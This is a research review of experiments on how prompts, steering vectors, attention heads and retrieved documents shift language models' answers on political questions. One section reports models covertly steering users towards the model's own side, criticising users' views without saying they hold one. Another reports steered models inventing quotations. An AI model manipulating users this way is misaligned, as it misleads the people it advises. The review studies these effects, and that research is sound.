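Context can still change a model's answer to a value question, and the persona experiments suggest how. Five conservative answers in a row are more probable if the assistant is playing a conservative than if it is playing a progressive, so its next answer is conservative too. The likelihood ratio here measures evidence about who is speaking, not about whether rent caps are a good idea. A prompt that turns a progressive answer into a conservative one may therefore have changed the role without changing the default stance. If so, a few lines suggesting another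 role could change the answer again.

### The same answer with different amounts of evidence behind it

A probability alone doesn't show how easily new evidence will change it. Two people with no prior view of a coin may both put the chance of heads at one half, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing 20 in 40. If each then sees another head, the first person's estimate rises to 0.60 and the second's to 0.51.

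Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models keep this distinction. They call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave a model some evidence about a coin, appended 16 new tosses, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on each part:

weight = 16 × (influence of the old evidence ÷ influence of the new evidence)

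An ideal observer who has already seen 64 tosses gives the old evidence four times as much influence as the new, and the weight is 64.

The models received the 64 tosses either as a toss-by-toss record or as a summary that gave only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence for predicting the coin. In six models, Li, Wu and colleagues selected cases where the record and the summary had produced almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3-32B treated the two forms alike under one wording of the question, but under another it gave the summary about five times the weight of the record.

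Larger models did no better. Across nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Three of the models did better when they reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote out the counts, and the tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Li, Wu and colleagues infer that a model keeps no running tally of its evidence but re-reads the text each time it answers, so the weight it gives the evidence depends on what it recovers from that re-reading.

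Context that corrects a political bias may change a model's answer without making the new answer hold up when the user objects. A prompt might contain twelve abstracts on rent control, or one sentence stating that twelve studies reached the same conclusion. Both prompts could produce the same answer but lead the model to respond differently to an objection, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer which prompt had the more stable effect. The coin experiments don't settle how large this difference is in politics. They also don't measure how firmly a model holds a belief from training, because no model has a trained-in view of an imaginary coin. Li, Wu and colleagues propose future work comparing two models finetuned to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability.

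The study also suggests that steering does not always simply shift the prior. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a steering vector added once, at the end of the record, produced the intended prediction. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of its effect remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for predictions based on a real record. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the effect in place, so the evidence from the tosses had removed it. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept the steered prediction about as well as one based on a real record. Only steering applied at every position behaved like the constant in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

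### Memory and context inside the network

Bayes' rule describes what goes into the network and what comes out. To see how context and weights combine inside it, researchers have studied the parts that carry them. Language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then adds to the numbers in these lists. Each layer contains a set of attention heads. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies information from the highest-scoring tokens into the current token's list. Another part of the layer, the MLP, transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

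In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", one attention head might attend to "London" and copy it forward. Another might attend to "Poland" and bring forward what earlier layers have retrieved about the country, which favours "Warsaw". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found heads that seemed to promote either the answer in the context or the one stored in the weights. Jin and colleagues (2024) called them context heads and memory heads, and proposed switching off one kind to strengthen the other. If the division held in general, a developer could make a model follow the documents it is given by finding the memory heads and weakening them.

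Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that it doesn't hold. Working mainly with Gemma, a small open model from Google, they switched off one component at a time and measured how the probabilities of the memorised answer and the context's answer changed. They compared prompts with no conflict, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer.

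Four heads stood out when the conflicting context was a single sentence. Switching off any one of them raised the probability of the context's answer by 11 to 18 percentage points. With the coherent paragraph, switching off one of these heads lowered that probability by 13 points, and switching off another lowered it by 17. The paper calls all four "context heads", although its description of the measurement suggests the opposite label, but the effect reverses whichever label is right. Li, Chen and Tong conclude that an influential head can carry memory and context at once, and that its role depends on what earlier layers have passed to it.

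The heads' effects also weren't additive. With the coherent paragraph, the model gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing the early heads alters the input to the later ones, which may then behave differently.

Their method avoids part of this problem by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that help under every kind of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. This restored the memorised answer in most cases, even when the coherent paragraph contradicted it. The memorised answer was therefore still recoverable when the model's output followed the document. Jeripity Venkata also recovered memorised answers by telling models to rely on their own knowledge.

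### What decides which source wins

The research on attention heads used only a few prompt formats. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's original experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used about 47,000 prompts on capitals and added smaller sets on athletes, authors, companies and languages.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, as Yu and colleagues' results had suggested, but this is partly because the smallest models had never learned the right answer on some topics and so followed the context. Answers about countries that people write about more often were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but in Qwen3-32B frequency made no difference. This may be because a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly. If so, an obscure political claim isn't necessarily stored weakly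 in the largest current models.

Post-training did not consistently raise or lower the share of memorised answers. It lowered the share by 12.7 points on average in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In Ministral-3, from the French company Mistral, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions and lowered it by 5 points in the Reasoning versions.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. When the prompt included a sentence stating a false capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer in the question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorised answer 95% of the time. Tests that word the question differently could therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether context can correct the same model. "Of course" probably signals that common knowledge should follow. Political questions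 often contain similar phrases, such as "as everyone knows" or "according to official figures", and users may not notice that they have included one.

Some results are hard to explain with any account based on evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, one model in Pythia, a family of open research models, went from following the context 29% of the time to 93%. In other families, the same filler could lower that rate by up to 38.8 points. Repeating the false sentence once brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%. A Bayesian reader would give an exact copy of a sentence a likelihood ratio of about 1, since it adds nothing new. The formula with the discount can't capture this, because it counts examples whether or not they are independent. Only the coherent paragraph had a dependable effect, raising the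 share of answers that followed the context in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

Fouilhé and colleagues also measured where in the network the choice between the memorised and contextual answers becomes visible. They converted the model's internal numbers after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Both therefore seem to remain possible until late in the computation, which is at least consistent with attention heads that carry both. All the prompts were plain text without chat formatting, so the exact percentages may not apply to chatbots as people use them.

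### Directions for political lean

To find a political lean inside a model, researchers look for a direction, which is a pattern across the activations that is stronger for conservative text and weaker for progressive text, or the reverse. They need this because a political lean isn't a single token they can follow through the layers, as the name of a capital city is. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such directions in the attention heads of three open models, with similar political perspectives lying closer together.

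Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for information about party inside Llama 3.1 8B. At each of the 32 layers she trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and predicts the author's party. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the layer 18 probe ranks the pair correctly 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, its answers were correct 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures ranking of pairs and the other measures accuracy on single tweets, but the model evidently encodes more about party than its answers show.

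She then steered the model along the probe's direction as it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. When steered left, the model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with a claim that about 41 million workers would benefit, which it attributed to the Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank. When steered right, it wrote that the raise would cost $1,200 per family and attributed the figure to the libertarian Cato Institute. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians of the matching party.

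Tam describes the effect as reliable, but some of her examples don't fit that description. When steered to the right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare and defended the constitutionality of a law that would expand the Supreme Court to 13 seats. Her examples show a range of effects, but not the share of the 150 prompts on which the model's stance changed.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, measured overall political position with the 62 statements of the Political Compass. They used the same Llama model but steered its attention heads, choosing the 256 (a quarter of the total) that best separated liberal from conservative statements. To make the model more conservative, they took each head's average output on conservative text, subtracted its average on liberal text, and added the difference to the head's output.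 They subtracted the difference to make the model more liberal. In English, the model's position moved in the intended direction under all 11 phrasings of the prompt, with hardly any unusable answers. Differences calculated from English text also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Outside English, though, steering sometimes damaged the answers. In Turkish, pushing the model towards liberal answers at the main setting raised the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies from 0.6 to 32.8. That is over half the questionnaire, so the remaining answers are a poor basis for judging the model's political position.

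Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used steering to reduce bias in small open models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Combining steering vectors from several layers cut their measure of social bias by about 50% and their measure of economic bias by less than 5%. The measure counts keywords, with "equality" and "inclusion" marking an answer as progressive and "heritage" and "stability" marking it as conservative. An answer could make the same argument without the listed words and score as neutral, so even the 50% drop is weak evidence that steering removed the bias.

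### A feature for the Chinese government's positions

Tam and Gurgurov each decided in advance which political contrast to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead compared whole models without specifying which differences to look for. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction that tends to be active for one kind of content, and only a few features are active at any moment. In the version Jiralerspong and Bricken designed, some features can describe only one of the two models, so they tend to pick up what the other model lacks.

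They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Those exclusive to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. The search was partly directed, because earlier work had led them to expect ideological features and they screened the dictionary for descriptions that looked concerning. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

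Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the party feature, Qwen produced something close to propaganda, and when they steered the feature in the opposite direction, it gave a more truthful answer. They repeated the test on 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers for agreement with the party's narratives and for coherence. Agreement rose and fell with the steering, while the answers stayed coherent. In Llama, the corresponding steering had almost no effect.

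A second comparison, between DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. This model is much smaller than the full DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek built it on Qwen3, so the result is only partly independent of the one for Qwen. The broad party feature appeared in every training run of the crosscoder for Qwen and Llama, including runs with different settings, but the narrower Chinese features appeared in only some runs.

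The test was small, with only thirty prompts chosen by the researchers, and the only rater was a model from Anthropic, where Bricken works. Still, the Tiananmen example shows that Qwen's weights contained enough to answer the question, because the steering supplied no facts. An audit of ordinary answers couldn't have shown this. At least part of the bias is that Qwen leaves out information it could give, and a document that adds the missing facts may do little to change that. Whether the model's activations also mark the official account as false has to be measured separately.

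### A stored ideology, or a direction that changes the output

Steering can't by itself show where a model's political bias is stored. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the steering term a·m can cancel a biased prior b whatever produced b. Any model that reads political text well also needs to tell a Republican's tweet from a Democrat's, whether or not it is biased towards either party. Steering along that distinction may only make the model write in one party's voice.

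A better test is to remove the direction and see whether the model's lean disappears. Tam did this, with mixed results. The model now completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain statement of his office. But it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", while a completion about repealing Obamacare kept a left-leaning framing. Tam gives three possible reasons. The model's own lean may be spread across its weights and never have been on this direction, in which case the direction encodes how the parties talk and isn't the source of the model's bias. Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found the largest. Or later layers may rebuild the signal from other copies.

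Even the label on a direction can be wrong. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that single-axis analyses can mix up different concepts. One of the strongest Republican features in Tam's model was active on attacks against the administration over taxes, immigration and censorship. This feature may partly encode opposition to whoever is in power, in which case it would fit Democrats equally well under a Republican president.

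Researchers also need to check that an effect comes from the specific direction they change, rather than from disturbing the network at all. The standard control is to compare it with a random direction of equal size. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, adding the bias direction reproduced biased scores and subtracting it nearly restored the normal ones, while a random direction had at most a tenth of the effect. The paper concludes that the direction is sufficient to change the scores, but may not be the only route by which bias reaches them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined cases where hints in the prompt had flipped models' answers. Steering along the matching direction recovered 7% to 20% of the flips, compared with less than 5% for a random direction,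 but left at least 80% unaccounted for.

By these standards, the party feature in Qwen is the best candidate for something stored. Suppressing it made the model give an answer it otherwise withheld, so the feature probably plays a part in Qwen's ordinary behaviour, and its effect was specific to one model. But Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether deliberate training or the mix of data produced it. The feature could also switch Qwen into a role that repeats the official line, with no connected set of beliefs behind it. Telling these apart would require checking whether steering also changes answers to related questions that never mention the party, and whether the feature becomes less active when the context contains hospital records or other corrective documents. None of the steering studies reports the second measurement, which would show directly whether a document reduces the bias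 inside the network or only outweighs it at the output.

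## Experiments with instructions, wording and examples on political questions

Unlike a retrieved article, much of the context a chatbot receives on political questions contains no evidence about a policy's effects. It may be an instruction to stay neutral, a role to play, a choice between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", or a remark that the user votes Republican. Such context should not change an ideal reader's view of those effects, but it does shift language models' answers, sometimes to the opposite side.

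### Instructions to be neutral

The simplest way to correct a model's lean is to ask it to be neutral. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford tested this in the study from which Schaul later took his questions. They put 30 political topics to 24 models and had Americans compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. A short instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the lean readers perceived, particularly among Republicans.

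With the instruction, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides, which reduced selection bias. But Harrison reports that neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Readers notice hedging much more easily than omitted facts, so we can't tell from their ratings whether an answer added the missing arguments or kept the old selection and hedged more. The topics were also mostly questions of values, so the study doesn't show what the instruction does to a false belief.

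In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined neutrality in terms of readers' approval and collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. Their definition doesn't require finding a political midpoint, but readers on both sides could approve of an answer that omits something neither side knows.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) describes a later run of the user study, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality. Hall warns that neutrality isn't the same as truth. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini did not pick either one when asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. An instruction to be neutral on contested questions doesn't list them, so the model's weights, which may be biased, determine which questions it treats as contested.

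Developers already use such instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and require neutral terms. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so the score doesn't show how much the system prompt contributes.

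### Assigned roles and worked examples

Other experiments push a model towards one side and measure how far it goes. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, used 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom. One asked whether the state should stop subsidising art with taxes. The researchers compared three kinds of context:

- a system prompt that assigned the model a left-wing or right-wing role;
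- a system prompt that also stated a position on each of nine topics, such as gun control and immigration;
- a user message with four worked examples, each a question on one of those topics with a left-wing or right-wing answer.

They counted the "yes" answers after left-wing context and subtracted the count after right-wing context.

In most models, including GPT-4.1, the system prompts changed few answers, and spelling out nine positions worked no better than giving the label alone. The worked examples produced larger shifts, mostly on economic questions, and the shifts grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Google's small Gemma 2 shifted on both economic and non-economic questions under all three methods. The finding that system prompts do little therefore fits the older models better than the newer ones. xAI has also visibly changed Grok,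 a deployed chatbot, by editing its system prompt.

Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the test questions, so that "yes" now meant less freedom. A model that had adopted a political position should have swapped its yes and no answers to keep that position. Most models instead shifted toward the opposite position, and by more than they had shifted before. Only the GPT-5 models and Gemma still shifted in the intended political direction.

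A model would produce this pattern if it said "yes" less often after left-wing examples than after right-wing ones, whatever the question. It would then seem to move left on questions where "yes" means less state spending and right on questions where "yes" means more. Bianchi and colleagues had mixed yeses and noes within each side's examples, so the models weren't just copying the most common answer. The paper raises the possibility that similar questionnaires were in the models' training data. Whatever the cause, the earlier shifts in most of these models are poor evidence of a change in political position.

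The final round mixed original and reversed questions, used nine examples, and added larger models and five more languages. GPT-5 mini and nano moved on both axes in every language. Most of the other models moved little, and mainly on personal freedom, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The strong effect on economic questions that the paper emphasises comes largely from the rounds that did not mix original and reversed questions.

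Asking a model to play a role without a political label seems to leave its lean mostly in place. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. In every model, the answers stayed concentrated in the left-libertarian quarter. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 70B's answers by 4.67 points on the economic axis and 7.18 on the social axis, which both run from −10 to 10.

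A prompt can evidently move a model a long way in a direction the prompt's writer did not intend. The label "left-libertarian" moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points to the right, further than the 1.59 points it moved under "right-authoritarian". The word "libertarian" may explain this, since in American usage it suggests free markets.

### Contested terms, premises and biographies

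Few users assign a chatbot a political role, but many reveal their politics in how they phrase a question. OpenAI's standard, quoted by MediaPost, is that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", so a model may match the user's tone but not the slant of the user's facts. OpenAI tested its models with 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The models gave more neutral answers to more neutral prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), so they did not fully meet the standard.

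Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured the effect in ten models, on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They call it ideological mimicry, meaning that the model's stance shifts towards the position the prompt signals. They wrote each question in two versions, one using each side's terms or assumptions, and scored every answer on a five-point scale. Changing only the contested terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points. Changing the premise, for example from migrants' contribution to growth to their pressure on public services, moved it by 1.14 points. Both figures are differences between the two opposed versions, so the shift from a neutral wording is smaller.

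The 1.14 figure is the less reliable of the two. In the multiple-choice half of the experiment, models rated their agreement with two statements, one for each side. Someone can agree without contradiction that immigration helps growth and that it strains services, but the scoring would record a two-point shift. The free-text answers, which showed larger premise effects in eight of the ten models, may also partly reflect models accepting the premise.

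Swapping the contested terms was a cleaner test because it left the underlying question unchanged. The seven open models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also put a short biography of the user before each neutral survey question. When the biography stated an ideology, the answers moved towards the user's side. A chatbot with memory could carry the user's ideology into later conversations. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, and failed to answer conservative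 users more often than liberal ones.

A question may hint at who is asking even when it doesn't describe the person. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three standard bias questionnaires to six leading models while varying the stated identity of the asker. They conclude that such audits partly measure how a model accommodates the kind of person who seems to be running the audit. If so, part of the lean that researchers attribute to the weights is a response to context.

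### The language of the question

Translating a question adds neither an argument nor a fact, yet in one comparison it changed more answers than any other method. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them disputes outside the United States. They compared each direct question with four variations. In the seven models that could answer in translation, the stance changed:

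- 30 times when the question was in a language of the country concerned;
- 27 times after an argument against the model's original stance;
- 25 times after an argument for each side;
- 15 times when the question's wording was reversed.

Translation covered only 18 of the issues, so its changes amount to 24% of the possible cases, compared with 16% for an opposing argument. But the counting favoured translation, because for seven disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers translated the question into both and recorded a change if either answer differed from the original. The opposing arguments were also very short, such as a clause stating that Russia invaded Ukraine to stop NATO, so the comparison doesn't show that language would matter more than a well-argued page of text.

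In those seven disputes, the model's stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek and Turkey's when it was in Turkish. The same weights can evidently produce arguments for either side, depending partly on the language of the question. Alali and colleagues attribute this to differences in the texts that models learn from in each language, which is plausible, but they didn't examine any training data.

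In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, no method changed the model's stance. DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, and only its stance on Xinjiang changed, under two of the four methods. Some political answers are thus much harder to change than others, even within one model.

### A skew that published findings can check

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict the results of published economic studies, so their answers could be checked against the findings, which isn't possible for most of these political questions. A model read a paragraph about a study's setting and predicted whether, for example, a minimum-wage rise had increased employment, reduced it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The researchers used four language models to identify 1,056 cases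 where someone who favours government intervention and someone who favours free markets would expect different results. In 878 of them, the published finding matched one of the two expectations.

Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the finding supported the interventionist expectation. On average they were right 70.3% of the time in those cases and 59.8% in the others. The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare but only 1.0 in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had small gaps in the other direction. Matching the questions by topic and difficulty reduced the overall gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

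Political preference is one possible cause. Another is that the models learned how often interventionist findings appear in economics journals, which would lead them to guess in that direction and do worse when the finding was market-oriented. In the 878 cases, 57.7% of the findings supported the interventionist side, as did 59.5% of the models' predictions that took either side. Either cause would produce the same error for a user who wants to know what one particular study found.

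Lee and colleagues then tried to shift the predictions with one worked example from a related study. The table shows average accuracy by which side the true finding supported.

| Example in the prompt | Closed models, interventionist finding | Closed models, market finding | Open models, interventionist finding | Open models, market finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 64.1% | 66.1% | 51.9% |
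| Uncontested | 66.8% | 65.0% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Interventionist | 67.5% | 66.9% | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| Market-oriented | 63.5% | 66.5% | 55.3% | 57.0% |

The average skew nearly disappears in the rows with an example, even one with no ideological content. Most of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy on interventionist findings, so the models would have become more balanced mainly by getting more answers wrong. However, these averages can't show whether the skew survived, because the rows cover different questions. The first row uses all 878 cases, while the others use separate sets of question-and-example pairs, with fewer than 300 pairs in each of the last two. The paper concludes that one example doesn't reliably correct the skew, which is fair as a claim about reliability.

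The examples also did not steer the models consistently. If an example pulled predictions towards its own side, replacing a market-oriented example with an interventionist one should have raised accuracy on interventionist findings and lowered it on market findings. In closed models, the replacement raised accuracy on interventionist findings by 4.0 points and on market findings by 0.4. Across individual models, the effect on market findings ranged from a fall of 18.3 points in Qwen3-14B to a rise of 12.2 in Llama 3.2 3B.

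### Advice and the model's own side

How even-handed a model is can depend on the kind of request. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Advising or Convincing?*, using six models and 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy. They first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a question while leaning one way, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally.

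Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4. Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's own side and *b* the score when the user leans against it, with positive numbers always favouring the model's side. Then

own influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

ask influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

Grok 4.6, for example, opposed cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Its replies to both users scored +4, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. A model that fully agreed with each user would score +4 and −4, so its own influence would be 0 and its ask influence would be 4.

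Asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. Anthropic's even-handedness test uses a similar request, so a high score on it may not carry over to other kinds of conversation. The models diverged when a user leaned one way on a policy question and wanted help thinking:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
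|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever the user already thought. The advice from Claude and Muse, an open model from Meta, looked almost identical, and an auditor who read only that advice would call both models neutral. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%.

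Across all five subject areas, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the answer the model gave when forced to choose, and 16% of the time when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't say it held a view. This covert steering was weaker in politics than across the five areas combined. Models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy, where only Grok's own influence exceeded 0.31.

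A model's own position can be detectable in its activations even when its advice shows little sign of it. Ministral followed users' political leans more closely than any other model, yet a probe on its activations predicted whether the user's side matched the model's own with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Probes trained on other subjects, such as etiquette and software, also worked on subjects outside their training data, which suggests that the probes do more than recognise progressive wording. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track a general assistant persona.

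They also steered the activations against the model's own side. This reversed the advice from Ministral and Qwen but hardly changed Muse's, while steering in a random direction by the same amount had almost no effect. The same steering didn't change the replies when the models were asked to argue for a given side. A model's position seems to affect its answers to some requests but not others, which would explain why passing one political test is weak evidence that it will pass another.

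### Why susceptibility is not correction

These shifts could mean that political bias in language models is shallow. If a few words can reverse an answer, the lean may be only a default role, which a developer could replace by putting a better one in every system prompt. The newer models in *Political Plasticity* took up either side in six languages, and all six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study could argue both sides. Neither result would be likely if training had left the models able to express only one political outlook.

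The problem with this conclusion is that wording shifts answers regardless of whether they were slanted to begin with, whereas a correction should depend on that slant. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiments, wording from the side that liberal users mostly favour moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, averaged over terms and premises. The opposite wording moved them only 0.23 points the other way. Someone using conservative wording to offset a liberal lean would therefore have got less than a third of the shift that liberal wording produced, and anyone who then asked in neutral terms would still get the original lean.

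A prompt without evidence can also correct a factual error only by luck or by bringing out something the model already encodes. In the rent-cap example, an instruction to be neutral might make the answer look more balanced by having the model present the case for and against a cap. But the model would probably still make the mistake of reporting that construction in the neighbouring city was unchanged, because nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

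The argument that the bias is shallow is stronger for pure value questions, where correcting it may mean only that the model keeps a balanced role throughout a conversation. The model would then need to keep that role when the user pushes against it. None of the six main studies tests this by putting a neutrality instruction in the system prompt and then varying the user's wording, stated politics and language. If the instruction worked, answers to opposed wordings should become more similar, and on questions with checkable answers, accuracy should rise on the side where it had been lower.

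## Experiments with retrieved political documents

Retrieved documents give a model evidence, or at least arguments, unlike changes in wording, assigned role or language, which can also shift its political answers. A developer can influence which documents reach the model, and Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* whether that influence can cancel the model's political lean.

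### Tilting retrieval against the model's lean

The researchers changed the embedder, the small model used to find the document most similar to the question. An embedder can favour one side's documents on a subject, even though similarity is supposed to reflect subject matter. For a question about the government's role in renewable energy, a standard embedder fetched a call for public purchasing of clean energy. After the researchers retrained it to prefer conservative documents, it fetched a Republican text in favour of free markets.

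The test had 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. A liberal document or answer scored −1 and a conservative one +1, while a document with both leanings or neither scored 0. The researchers averaged these scores over all the questions. They measured the model's own bias without any document, the bias of the one document retrieved for each question, and the bias of the answers the model gave after reading it. They then related the three by a straight line:

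answer bias = s × retrieval bias + model's own bias + ε

The sensitivity s is how far the answers move for each unit of change in retrieval, and ε covers all other influences, such as whether the document is relevant. The bias of the document collection has no separate term because it affects the answers through the documents the embedder retrieves. To plot the line, Kim and colleagues ran each model with 20 embedders that they had retrained to different degrees.

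| Model | Answers without a document | Answers with the standard embedder | Retrieval bias that balances the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

With the standard embedder, which had a liberal retrieval bias of −0.43, Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged −0.50. They averaged 0 when the retrieval bias was +0.40. A change of 0.83 in retrieval bias therefore moved the answers by 0.50, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.60. At that sensitivity, balanced retrieval would have left the answers at about −0.24. If every retrieved document leaned clearly one way, the standard embedder retrieved about 57 conservative and 143 liberal documents for the 200 questions, while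 balanced answers required about 140 conservative and 60 liberal documents.

A problem with the formula is that it fits the same numbers only with a large ε. Without ε, it predicts −0.85 + 0.60 × (−0.43) = −1.11 for Llama 3.1 8B with the standard embedder, which is off the end of the scale. The measured value was −0.50, so ε has to be about +0.61, larger than the effect of the documents' slant. Giving the model mostly liberal documents therefore made its answers much less liberal. One likely reason is that the model was told to choose the best answer when it had no document, but the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when it had one, so its choice partly reflects which option the document supports. An irrelevant document would also push the average towards 0, because it gives the model little reason to pick either side.

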